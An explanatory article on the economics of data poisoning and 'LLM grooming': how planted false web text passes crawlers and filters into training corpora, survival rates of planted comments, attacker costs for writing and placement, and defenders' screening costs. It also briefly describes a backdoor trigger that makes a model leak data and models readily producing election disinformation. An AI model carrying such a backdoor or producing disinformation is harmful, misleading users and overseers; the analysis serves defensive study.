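# The cost of producing false text for AI training data and the cost of screening it out

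## How web text becomes training data

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learns to predict text by processing an enormous amount of existing writing. Most of this writing, called the training corpus, comes from the public web. Anyone can publish there, so anyone can try to influence what future models learn by posting false articles and hoping that developers collect them. Language models have made such articles very cheap to write, but finding out whether an article is true still takes far more effort. The difference in cost between posting false text and keeping it out of the corpus depends on what happens to a page between publication and training.

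### From a web page to a corpus

Suppose someone sets up a small website and posts a well-written 600-word article falsely stating that a certain town's tap water contains dangerous amounts of lead. At this stage the author controls everything and pays all the costs, which are a domain name and some hosting. To avoid even that expense, the author could post the text in the comment section of someone else's site, a method that *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies in detail.

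Next, a crawler has to visit the page. Crawlers are programs that follow links and copy what they find. A site's owner can ask them to stay away by listing them in a plain text file named robots.txt. About 13% of 668,523 sites in a September 2026 sample had rules for AI crawlers, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*, though that figure includes sites whose rules let the crawlers in. Compliance is voluntary. Anthropic states that its crawlers obey the file, and on 30 October 2026 it began to honour a more general signal meaning "no AI training". These measures help publishers who want to keep their work out of models, but whoever wrote the water article wants it included.

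The best-known crawler belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit that has collected web pages since 2007 and, according to beSpacific's *Common Crawl*, offers them free. Its October 2026 archive contains 2.16 billion pages. A new site has a fair chance of a visit but no guarantee. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that about 0.7 billion of that month's 2.14 billion pages came from addresses the crawler had never visited before. Common Crawl decides where its crawler goes and pays to run it. Some laboratories also pay to run their own training crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, uses licensed text as well as text from the public internet.

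Most of what a crawler brings back is layout code, menus and scripts. Extraction software strips these out and keeps the readable text. In the August archive, the raw pages take up 84.78 tebibytes after compression and the extracted text takes up 5.84, or about 7%. Common Crawl supplies this extracted text, and developers who prefer to use their own tools pay for the computing. Common Crawl's crawler does not run scripts, so it can miss text that appears only after a browser runs one. *Pravda in the pipeline*, which covers a search of Common Crawl for propaganda by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, describes pages from a Chinese influence operation, Glassbridge, that were archived without their text because it loads this way.

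From this point on the developer makes the decisions and pays for them. One step removes duplicates, so that a hundred identical copies of the water article may shrink to one. Then come the filters. Graf and colleagues reconstructed those behind Dolma 3, an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, and they give a good idea of what such filters measure:

- Simple rules drop pages from blocked addresses, pages of the wrong length, and pages with too many symbols or too much repetition.
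- A language filter keeps a page only if a small classifier puts the probability that it is English above 0.65, and only if it contains at least two very common words.
- A quality classifier scores the page, and the page stays if its score passes a threshold that depends on its topic.

None of these tests checks whether the town's water contains lead. But the filters do remove a lot of text, and Graf and colleagues estimate that an attempt to plant a comment on a randomly chosen page gets text into the corpus only about 0.13% of the time.

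A page's presence in Common Crawl is therefore weak evidence that a model learned from it. DFRLab looked for stronger evidence by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model, the opening sentence of a known article and letting it continue. The model completed a 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The same method recovered nothing from the Russian site Reliable Russian News, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or the model could have learned from them without being able to repeat them, since models tend to reproduce only text that appeared many times in their training data.

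### Tokens, mixing and training

Developers measure a corpus in tokens, the pieces into which software cuts text before a model processes it. A token is a short word or part of a longer one. In English it averages roughly three-quarters of a word, so the water article is about 800 tokens long. The count depends on the software. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, describes a corpus of 12.5 trillion tokens and reports that the same text would be more than 15 trillion by the other methods it compared.

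Training corpora have grown quickly. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) lists 300 billion tokens for the Pythia research models, about 1.8 trillion for Meta's Llama 2, 15.6 trillion for Llama 3 and 18 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen2.5. DeepSeek trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 180,000 years to read that many, and the water article would make up one part in 40 billion of the total. No staff could check a corpus that large, so software does nearly all of the selecting.

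The developer also decides the proportions. Llama 3's mix was roughly half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English. The order of the text can matter too. *Think Twice* (2026), the report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes a corpus of 805 billion tokens, small by current standards, divided into three phases. The first 69% is broad web text, books, articles and code. The next 26% contains more mathematics, science and software engineering, and the last 5% is curated technical prose, proofs and reference material. The water article, if it were kept, would belong in the first phase.

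Some developers start with text that others have already processed. About 70% of the Motif 3 corpus comes from collections that the chipmaker NVIDIA had processed and released. NVIDIA chose and paid for the filters used on that part, and Motif's developers received the filtered text, including any false pages that NVIDIA had let through.

In pretraining, which comes next, the model predicts each token in the corpus from the ones before it and adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors. The developer pays for the computing, which is very expensive for a large model. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers and reward the kinds of answer they prefer. They control this material closely, so the author of a web page has little chance of getting anything into it directly. Post-training can weaken what the model learned from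 bad pages during pretraining without removing it altogether.

### Training and retrieval

The water article can also reach a chatbot's answer without being used in training. Many chatbots use retrieval, which means they search the web when a user asks a question, read a few of the results and write an answer from them. The company that runs the chatbot chooses the search system and pays for each search.

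AI companies distinguish between collecting pages for training and retrieving them to answer users. OpenAI uses GPTBot for training, a second crawler for search, and a third program to open pages when a user's request calls for them. A site can allow one and block another, but if it allows both training and search, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both. A false page can therefore end up in both training data and search results.

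Retrieval and training differ greatly in speed. Bruce Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a technology journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false article that ranked technology journalists by how well they ate hot dogs and put himself first. Chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. Despite Schneier's title, they had almost certainly retrieved the article rather than been trained on it, because developers do not collect, filter and train on new text within a day. Motif 3, whose report appeared in August 2026, was trained on data that ended in March.

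The remedies differ too. A company can stop a chatbot from retrieving a site by blocking its address, as DFRLab points out, and site owners who opt out of OpenAI's search crawler can expect the change to take effect in about 24 hours. But whoever wrote the water article can get around a block by buying a new address or posting on a site that nobody wants to block. When a model has already learned false text, further training may help. A researcher quoted by Nolan (2025) in *Fortune* described preliminary evidence that training on clean, curated data weakens the effect of planted text, so DFRLab's claim that the only fix is to train the model again from the start is probably too strong. Further training still costs more than adding a line to a blocklist, and the developer has to notice the problem first.

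### What to call the false text

Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), like most writing on the subject, distinguishes disinformation, which is deliberately false, from misinformation, which is inadvertently false. The water article is disinformation if its author knows the water is safe, but a neighbour who believes it and reposts it is spreading misinformation. Because the text is the same in both cases, a filter based only on the text cannot tell them apart.

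Data poisoning means placing text in a training corpus to change how the resulting model behaves. The change may be a false belief, or it may be something else, such as a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when a particular phrase is present. In Anthropic's example, a model could leak sensitive data whenever a prompt contains a phrase the attacker chose. The documents that teach a backdoor may make no factual claims, so fact-checking would not find them.

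The newer term "LLM grooming" means publishing propaganda in bulk so that language models learn or retrieve it. It comes from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), which applied it to Pravda, a network of automated sites that republish millions of pieces of pro-Kremlin material. Companies also try to influence what chatbots mention, but the Project distinguishes grooming from ordinary search optimisation by its malign intent.

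Writers disagree about how grooming relates to poisoning. Danet (2025), in *LLM Grooming*, distinguishes classical poisoning, which corrupts datasets that developers curate, from grooming, which floods public sources such as web archives. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* treats grooming as a form of poisoning that targets chatbots' search engines as well as training data. Danet's distinction is hard to maintain because a public web archive becomes a curated dataset as soon as a developer filters it. It is clearer to classify text by how it is meant to reach the model. Text that someone places to change a model through its training is poisoning, in any quantity. Bulk propaganda aimed at either training or retrieval is grooming, and it is also poisoning when it targets training.

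A text can be false, machine-written or low in quality without being either of the other two, though people also tend to confuse these properties. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield published a fraudulent paper in *The Lancet* linking the MMR vaccine to autism. It was false, but a human wrote it, in the competent prose of a medical journal. A machine-written summary of program code can be correct and clear, and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists such summaries among the material that Mellum2's developers deliberately added to their corpus. A bus timetable that a volunteer typed out for a village website is true and human-written, but a quality filter would rate it as poor text because it is mostly numerals and may contain fewer than two common English words.

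The usual filters measure quality, or sometimes origin, rather than accuracy. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek filtered its web data to remove "batched auto-generated and templated content". That would remove accurate weather forecasts that all follow one template, but would miss propaganda written by hired writers.

### Brandolini's law

The worry that false claims take less effort to make than to refute is older than language models. In 1845 the economist Frédéric Bastiat wrote that his opponents could state a half-truth in a few words, while showing that it was incomplete took a long and dry dissertation. In January 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini wrote on Twitter that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. The remark became known as Brandolini's law, although no measurement supported it. During the COVID-19 pandemic the Canadian journalist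 Jeff Yates spent three days checking a video that had taken 15 minutes to make. Assuming eight-hour days, the checking took nearly a hundred times as long as the production.

Language models lowered the cost of producing false text. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023) forecast that cheap machine-written misinformation would become an imminent threat to the web, and noted that Common Crawl already contained unwanted text. The main expense in its experiments was OpenAI's fee for using the model. In *I'm worried about adversarial training data*, the blogger vgel extended the concern to training, because models are trained on text from the same internet where their output is posted, and sites that anyone can post on, such as Reddit and GitHub, are heavily represented in that text. *VEX-Bench* (2026) reported that verification cost between 3 and 169 times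 as much as generation.

Brandolini's law does not apply unchanged to training data, because Brandolini was thinking of public argument, where somebody has to answer the false claim in front of an audience. A developer has no audience to persuade. It can drop the water article without learning anything about the town's water, if it is willing to lose some accurate articles too.

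## What the cost asymmetry is and how to measure it

Brandolini's law compares the work that two people do on a single claim. The worry about training data is broader. It is that attackers can corrupt what models learn for much less than developers must pay to prevent it, and that this will remain true. That conclusion rests on six premises:

1. False text is cheap to write.
2. Enough of it gets past crawlers and filters into the training corpus.
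3. That amount changes what the model says or does.
4. Telling false text from sound text costs much more than writing it.
5. Somebody gains enough from the attack to pay for it.
6. Falling prices do not close the gap.

The conclusion depends on all six premises. If an article still required a writer paid $500, a campaign of 100,000 articles would cost $50 million, and few people would try it. If filters removed nearly everything, almost none of the cheap text would reach a model. If a model repeated the story about lead in the town's water only after training on a million copies, getting a thousand copies into the corpus would achieve nothing. If developers could recognise false text as cheaply as attackers write it, they would remove it. If nobody gained from the attack, nobody would bother to carry it out. Without premise 6, the cost gap could exist this year but disappear within three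 years.

The premises are not independent, because cheaper language models affect premises 1, 4 and 6 at once. Most are also matters of degree. If they were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the conclusion would have only about a 26% chance.

Premise 4 is the easiest to misread, because verifying a text is different from screening it. To verify the water article, somebody may have to find test results or telephone the water company, which costs far more than writing the article. A classifier can screen it in a tiny fraction of a second, at far less than the cost of writing it. So the premise is secure if developers have to verify the text they keep, but doubtful if screening is good enough.

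### Three ratios

"Asymmetry" can refer to any of three ratios, which can differ a hundredfold in the same situation.

The unit ratio is the cost of verifying one document divided by the cost of writing it. Brandolini's order of magnitude is a unit ratio of about ten, and *VEX-Bench* reports unit ratios from 3 to 169. The unit ratio is the easiest ratio to measure because a researcher needs only two prices.

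The campaign ratio is what a defender spends to keep harm below a set level, divided by what attackers spend to reach that level. Whoever calculates the ratio has to specify the level, such as a chatbot repeating the lead story in 1% of its answers about the town. The ratio includes all of each side's costs, including those of articles that never reach a corpus and sound pages that the developer loses.

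The exchange ratio is the extra defence spending needed to cancel one extra dollar of attack spending. It can be low for a developer that has already spent a lot on good filters, and high for one that has spent little. If both sides keep raising their budgets, the ratio helps determine which runs out of money first.

Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026), in *Make the Adversary Spend More*, propose a related measure for network security, where defenders set up decoy computers to waste intruders' time. They divide the effort attackers spend by the resources the defender spends, so a high number favours the defender. They recommend the measure for ranking defences, not for stating what an attack costs, and warn that a defender can log its own costs precisely but can only infer the attacker's. Campaign ratios also depend on inferred attacker costs.

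### Both sides' costs in one example

The attacker's total cost is

A = (n/q)(g + d) + F

and the developer's is

D = N(s + f·v) + L

All the values below are invented round numbers. Two of them are close to averages in *VEX-Bench*, which reports 1.45 cents to write an article and 17.86 cents for an AI agent to check it.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| n | False documents the attacker needs in the corpus | 1,000 |
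| q | Survival rate | 1% |
| g | Cost of writing one document | 1 cent |
| d | Cost of placing one document | 4 cents |
| F | Fixed costs, such as software and accounts | $2,000 |
| N | Documents the developer screens | 1 billion |
| s | Cost of screening one document | $0.00001 |
| f | Share of documents sent to verification | 0.1% |
| v | Cost of verifying one document | 18 cents |
| L | Value of sound text lost | Left open |

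The term n/q follows Graf and colleagues, who divide the number of documents an attacker wants by the chance that each attempt succeeds. Their success rate of 0.13% includes attempts on pages that have no comment section. For posted comments, their numbers imply a survival rate of about 4%, so 1% is a plausible value for q.

To get 1,000 false documents into the corpus, the attacker has to place 100,000. Writing and placing them costs 5 cents each, or $5,000 in total, and the fixed costs bring A to $7,000. The developer screens a billion documents for $10,000, then verifies a million of them at 18 cents each, for $180,000. D is therefore $190,000 plus L. Verifying all billion would have cost $180 million.

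The unit ratio is 18. The campaign ratio, excluding L, is about 27, so the developer spends $190,000 on a defence that anyone with $7,000 can defeat. The two ratios are similar only by coincidence. If a new model cut the cost of writing an article to a tenth of a cent, the unit ratio would rise to 180. But writing accounts for only $1,000 of the attacker's $7,000, and the rest goes to placing the articles and to fixed costs, so A would fall only to $6,100 and the campaign ratio would rise only to 31.

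Now suppose that 100 attackers each have a different false story to plant, and that they all give up because the same screening means each would have to spend the $7,000. Together they would have had to spend $700,000. The developer still spends about $190,000, so the campaign ratio falls to about 0.27. Attackers can therefore have the more expensive task even when the unit ratio is high, as it is here, where verifying an article still costs 18 times as much as writing it.

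This result depends on cheap screening handling most of the articles. If the 100 attackers placed their 10 million articles and the developer had to verify every one, its bill would rise by $1.8 million and the campaign ratio would be about 2.8.

Calculating the exchange ratio requires one more invented number. An attacker who spends an extra $5,000 can place another 100,000 articles, so that 2,000 reach the corpus instead of 1,000. If a second round of screening costs $10,000 and halves the survival rate, the number falls back to 1,000, and the exchange ratio is $10,000 divided by $5,000, or 2. If all 100 attackers spend the extra $5,000, the same $10,000 offsets $500,000 of attack spending, and the ratio is 0.02.

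### Which quantities matter most

The next table returns to a single attacker and changes one quantity at a time.

| Change | Attacker's cost | Developer's cost | Campaign ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7,000 | $190,000 | 27 |
| q rises to 10% | $2,500 | $190,000 | 76 |
| q falls to 0.1% | $52,000 | $190,000 | 3.7 |
| q falls to 0.01% | $502,000 | $190,000 | 0.4 |
| f rises to 1% | $7,000 | $1,810,000 | 259 |
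| f falls to 0.01% | $7,000 | $28,000 | 4 |
| f falls to zero | $7,000 | $10,000 | 1.4 |
| L is $10,000 | $7,000 | $200,000 | 29 |
| L is $1 million | $7,000 | $1,190,000 | 170 |

Defence becomes unaffordable most quickly when more documents go to verification. Sending fewer helps until the ratio reaches 1.4, where screening is the only cost left. Lowering the survival rate has no such limit, although an attacker with enough money can respond by placing more articles.

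L is harder to estimate because it depends on what a sound page is worth to the developer. If the filters wrongly drop 1% of the billion pages, the developer loses 10 million sound pages. At a tenth of a cent each, L is $10,000 and hardly matters. At 10 cents each, it is $1 million, more than five times the rest of the bill.

A developer cannot set these quantities separately, because a stricter filter lowers q but also throws out more sound text or sends more documents to verification. The developer can choose whether to verify the suspicious documents or drop them. The attacker placed only 100,000 articles, so at least nine-tenths of the million suspicious documents in the example came from somebody else. If those are sound, verification at 18 cents a document is worth paying for only when a sound page is worth more than about 20 cents. An ordinary web page is probably worth less than that,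 since Common Crawl gives away two billion of them a month, but a page might be worth more if it is one of only three about a town's water supply.

If the developer drops the suspicious documents, f is zero, so the cost of verification disappears from the formula and the unit ratio no longer matters. The outcome then depends mainly on how much false text a cheap filter stops (q) and how much good text it throws away (L).

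### The precedent of email spam

Email spam is a useful comparison because researchers have estimated the costs on both sides. *The economics of spam*, a set of MIT lecture notes, puts the retail price of sending spam at $60 per million messages, or 0.006 cents each. Someone earning $15 an hour who takes three seconds to recognise and delete a message uses more than a cent of working time. The unit ratio, which is the cost of removing a message divided by the cost of sending it, was therefore around 200. Judging by that ratio alone, we would expect email to have become unusable, but it did not.

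The lecture notes cite a study in which about 350 million spam messages led to about 10,000 clicks and 28 attempted purchases. Even at $100 an order, 28 orders bring in $2,800, while sending that many messages at the retail price would have cost $21,000. Spammers who ran their own botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, had much lower costs and could still make a profit. Filters were a large part of the reason for so few orders, though people also ignored some of the messages and some addresses did not exist. At the researchers' test accounts with Gmail and Yahoo, fewer than one message in 10,000 reached the inbox. A big email provider can use one filter to protect all its users against all spammers, just as the developer in the example used the same screening against 100 attackers.

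Researchers know this much about spam because they obtained data from inside the business. *The Underground Economy of Spam* estimated the cost of a campaign using data from servers that controlled the Cutwail botnet and a copy of Spamdot.biz, a forum where large spammers traded. Similar access to an operation that plants text for language models would let researchers replace many of the invented numbers above with real ones.

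But keeping email usable was expensive. A single botnet sent about a third of all spam in 2010. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) reported that the botnet's owners made about $2.7 million from it, and that the world probably spent more than $1 billion on keeping spam out. If the rest of the spam earned money at the same rate, defenders spent more than 120 times what spammers made. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year and brought spammers and the merchants they advertised about $200 million in revenue worldwide, a ratio of roughly 100 to 1.

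Both figures differ from a campaign ratio because they compare costs with what spammers earned instead of what they spent, and Rao and Reiley's total also includes the nuisance of spam. But profitable spammers spend less than they earn, so dividing defence spending by attack spending would give a number higher than 120. A high campaign ratio does not necessarily mean that attackers win. Defenders outspent spammers a hundredfold and kept email usable, which was worth the money to the people who relied on it.

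Anderson and colleagues also count the inconvenience of missing an important message that a filter mistook for spam, which is the same kind of loss as L. They thought society was fighting cybercrime very inefficiently, and recommended spending less on products such as antivirus software and more on catching the criminals, since a small number of gangs were behind many of the incidents. Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) reports that the overall pattern was much the same when the team repeated the study seven years later.

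The comparison with spam fails when the attacker is not trying to make money. A spammer gives up when sales no longer cover costs, but a propagandist may have nothing to sell and may count it a success when a chatbot repeats a false story. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues describe an attack as attractive while the target's value to the attacker, multiplied by the chance of getting it, exceeds the cost. For an attacker with a mission, that value may be practically unlimited, so a defender can slow the attack but cannot make it too expensive. Opportunists who attack in bulk may stop when the cost rises modestly. An increase from $7,000 to $52,000 would probably deter a shop that wants chatbots to recommend its shoes, but a government could easily afford it.

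Feedback also differs between email spam and false training text. Email users press a button to report spam, which gives the filter fresh examples within hours, and a message that gets through wastes a few seconds of one person's time. Readers have no such button to tell a developer that a page in its corpus is false, and if the page changes the model, everyone who asks about the town's water may get the wrong answer. But the attacker also has less information. A spammer can count orders within days and change the message, while someone who plants text for training may wait months for the next model to find out whether any of it worked.

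## What it costs to get a false document into a training corpus

In the invented example, the attacker paid 1 cent to write each document and 4 cents to place it, and 1% of the placed documents reached the corpus. Researchers have since published real figures for some of these quantities. Machine writing is now so cheap that its exact price hardly affects the total, and placing a text usually costs more. The share of placed documents that reach the corpus affects the total most and is the hardest of the three to measure.

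### Writing

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated how much language models would save a propagandist who needs short social media posts of about 40 tokens. The inputs came mostly from press reports about Russian "troll farms", offices whose staff post under false names. Wages ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour, based on job advertisements and an offer to a reporter who had applied for a job. Staff had to produce between 5 and 25 posts an hour. Musser drew thousands of random combinations from these ranges and calculated an average cost of 44 cents per human-written post.

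A model could generate the same post for between 0.06 and 2.4 cents of computing. But Musser expected most propagandists to check posts before publishing them, so the main calculation includes a human reviewer. The machine is cheaper than the human writer when

(w/(αL) + IC) / p < w/L

Here w is the hourly wage and L is the number of posts a person writes in an hour, so w/L is the cost of a human-written post. A reviewer checks posts α times as fast as a writer writes them, IC is the computing cost of a post, and p is the share of the model's posts that are usable.

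If a person writes a post for 44 cents, a reviewer works six times as fast as a writer, and computing costs 1 cent per post, then generating and reviewing a post with a model costs 8.3 cents. If three-quarters of the posts are usable, each usable one costs about 11 cents. Musser varied the reviewer's speed from 2 to 10 times the writer's and found that, on average, a model was worth using once a quarter of its posts were usable. With three-quarters usable, a campaign of 10 million posts would save about $3 million, though the estimate ranges from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

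The wage figures come from a handful of reports, all about Russia, and real offices may be less productive than their quotas. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of 400 at Russia's Internet Research Agency that published almost 1,000 items a week at the height of the 2016 American election campaign. If each person worked 40 hours a week at the middle of Musser's wage range, each item cost nearly $90 in wages, although the staff presumably did other work too.

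Most of the 11 cents pays for the reviewer. Someone writing for a training corpus can do without a reviewer, because no reader has to believe the text and few people may ever see it. At the GPT-4 price that Musser quotes, an 800-token article like the one about the town's water would have cost about 4.8 cents in 2023. *VEX-Bench*'s average in 2026 was 1.45 cents. At Musser's middle wage, having someone read the article once would add about 22 cents, and having them spend two hours writing it would cost about $11.

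Companies that sell access to models can try to raise the price of propaganda by closing the accounts of customers who generate it. Musser calculated that if a propagandist can switch to a free, downloadable model that works 90% as well as the commercial one, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of a campaign of 10 million posts, or less than 2.5 cents a post. Refusals by the models also add little to the cost. Williams and colleagues sent 2,200 requests for British election disinformation to 13 models, the newest from April 2024, and most of the models broadly complied without any attempt to trick them. Newer models may refuse more often, but nobody can take back the old ones that people have already downloaded.

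Propagandists could also copy articles, which was cheaper than writing them. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined DC Weekly, a fake American news site that belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until 20 September 2023 its operators copied articles word for word from outlets such as RT, sometimes replacing the original outlet's name with their own. Then they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, and daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The researchers could not find out what the articles cost. Copying is almost free, so the model probably saved little money per article, but it let the operators take stories from mainstream outlets and give them a pro-Russian slant. The rewritten text also no longer matched the source, which matters for a training corpus because developers remove duplicates.

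Other operations work the same way. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) reports leaked prompts and repetitive wording in French articles that investigators attribute to Storm-1516, another Russian operation.

### What "persuasive" means for each audience

A false document meets up to three audiences on its way into a model's answers, and "persuasive" means something different for each.

A text persuades a reader if the reader agrees with its claim more after reading it. Experimenters usually measure agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. A quality filter accepts any page that scores above a threshold. Graf and colleagues tested a page with a comment asserting that gravity does not exist in Australia, and the page scored about 300 times the threshold for its topic. A model in training has no agreement to measure, so a planted text works if the model later gives the text's claim a higher probability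 than it otherwise would have.

Nearly all research on persuasion concerns human readers, and it suggests that machines write ordinary articles about as persuasively as people do, or slightly more so. An early study, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared articles by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, with real covert propaganda. In a similar test, Wack and colleagues showed 880 Americans articles about Ukraine from before and after the site DC Weekly adopted AI, and the two sets were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference between models and humans. But the individual results varied widely, and none of the studies that used fixed texts rather than conversations tested a model newer than GPT-4.

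The best recent evidence on fixed text comes from Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. They asked 7,996 British readers how far they agreed with political statements before and after reading a paragraph on the subject. Paragraphs written with the help of 2025 models moved readers 1.41 points further than paragraphs that people wrote alone. The advantage was 2.87 points when the model had greatly changed how the writer came across, for example by making the writer seem more confident or better informed. There was no significant advantage when the model had changed that impression little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that models writing fixed text are at least as convincing as non-experts and can match experts.

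Models have a clearer advantage in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems compete with elite debaters, including four world champions, and the AI shifted people's opinions 4.6 points further. Coaching the debaters narrowed the gap, which disappeared when the AI also had to write as briefly and slowly as a person. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots from four developers shifted opinions more than a short video of a human advocate did.

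These results do not apply to an article in a training corpus, because an article cannot reply to its reader. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. For GPT-4.5, the conversation was 52% more persuasive. These percentages imply that the messages alone moved readers by about 7 points, which is still a substantial effect for a text that takes a minute to read.

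Persuading readers helps an attacker influence training only indirectly, because people who believe an article may repost it, creating more copies at no cost to the attacker. Otherwise, the article only has to get past the filters and into the corpus. To do that it must be fluent, and machine-written text almost always is.

### Placing

An attacker has to put the text online, either on their own site, which means paying for a domain name and a server, or on someone else's, which may require an account. Musser leaves these costs out of the model but notes that maintaining a large set of false accounts often costs more than producing the content.

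Most platforms verify a phone number by sending it a code before they open an account, and vendors with large banks of SIM cards sell these verifications in bulk. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of their prices. In the year to July 2025, the average verification cost $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, 26 cents in the United States and 10 cents in Britain. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification.

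The price list understates the cost, because many verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's service worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. At 26 cents an attempt, with no refunds, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the first vendor and 29 cents or less from the second. Platforms also close accounts they identify as false, so the attacker has to buy replacements.

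Buying comments directly is simpler. The same university page cites a 2022 study in which about 10 euros bought 200 fake comments on a social media post, or roughly 5 cents each. At *VEX-Bench*'s rate, a 40-word comment costs less than a tenth of a cent to write, so placing it costs more than 50 times as much as writing it. This comparison is rough because crawlers cannot read much of what people post on social media, and comments on ordinary websites may cost more or less.

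The more articles someone publishes on their own site, the less each one costs to publish. If a domain name and hosting cost $100 a year, ten articles would cost $10 each. The 22,889 articles that DC Weekly published between April and November 2023 would cost less than half a cent each, but a developer can exclude them all with one blocklist entry. Spreading them over 1,000 sites would make them harder to block, but would cost $100,000 a year, or more than $4 an article.

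An attacker who loses a site can soon buy another. The BBC exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, and within a few months *The New York Times* reported on several similar sites that used the same methods. Getting crawlers to visit takes longer. The English-language Pravda site had been publishing since 2023, but DFRLab found only 37 of its articles in Common Crawl in November 2024. If crawlers collect little from a new site for its first year, the delay may be a bigger loss to the attacker than the money.

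### Surviving

Graf and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed estimate of how much placed text survives. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities: that somebody can add text to a given page, that the text remains after a crawler copies the page and software extracts the readable part, and that the page then passes the developer's filters.

They applied the method to public comments. To avoid posting on real websites, they replaced the existing comments on archived pages with their own questions and answers, which averaged about 37 words. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 archive and detected comments on 3.4% of them. The inserted text survived extraction 71.9% of the time. The rule-based filters, the language filter and the quality classifier then passed 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1% of the pages that reached each one, which leaves 5.5%. Multiplying 3.4%,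 71.9% and 5.5% gives 0.13% of the scanned pages.

The wording of the comments had little effect on whether they passed the filters. Genuine comments passed 7.2% of the time, which was not significantly more often than planted ones. Graf and colleagues also had a model revise planted comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback, but this did not significantly improve the pass rate. The filters score whole pages, so whether a short comment passes depends mostly on the text around it.

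The 0.13% rate includes pages without comments. For a comment that is already on a page, the rate is about 4% (71.9% times 5.5%). The table shows what each rate would imply for an attacker who wants 1,000 comments in the corpus, if every attempt cost 5 cents.

| What counts as an attempt | Success rate | Attempts needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any page in the archive | 0.13% | 744,000 | $37,200 |
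| Any page with comments, if only 23% accept the attempt | 0.9% | 112,000 | $5,600 |
| A comment that appears on a page | 4% | 25,300 | $1,270 |

The top and bottom rows differ about thirtyfold, although they describe the same attack. The bottom row is the better estimate because the attacker pays the 5 cents only when a comment is posted. Software can skip a page with nowhere to comment almost instantly, so such pages cost the attacker hardly anything. Combining the 0.13% rate with the full cost of a comment therefore overstates the cost of the attack by a factor of about 30.

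The middle row adjusts for comment sections that require an account. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that only about 23% of pages with comments let visitors post without one. On the others, an attacker has to buy an account or give up. This adjustment brings the rate close to the invented 1%.

Even 4% may be too high for a real campaign. The pages in the experiment were already in the archive, and the comments that Graf and colleagues replaced had already got past each site's moderators. In a real campaign, a spam filter might block an attacker's comment, a moderator might delete it before a crawler arrived, or the crawler might never return to the page. The estimate uses only the Dolma 3 filters, and a large laboratory's private filters could be much stricter. It is also a poor guide to articles on an attacker's own site, where the filters would score the attacker's text rather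 than mostly somebody else's, and where a blocklist could remove all of it.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is a larger share than Wikipedia's 0.067% of Dolma 3. But reaching 0.13% would mean commenting on every page that carries comments, about 73 million pages in the October 2026 archive. At 5 cents each, the comments would cost about $3.7 million.

Paying for space on a web page does not always get text into a training corpus. Graf and colleagues also examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts. When they revisited 10,000 pages with software that runs scripts, most of the advertisements loaded, but in separate frames that the crawler could not read, and no advertiser's words appeared in the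 text of the page. The text of a paid press release, by contrast, is part of the page. DFRLab got Llama 3.1 405B Base to reproduce, almost word for word, a press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about a documentary on the Iraq War.

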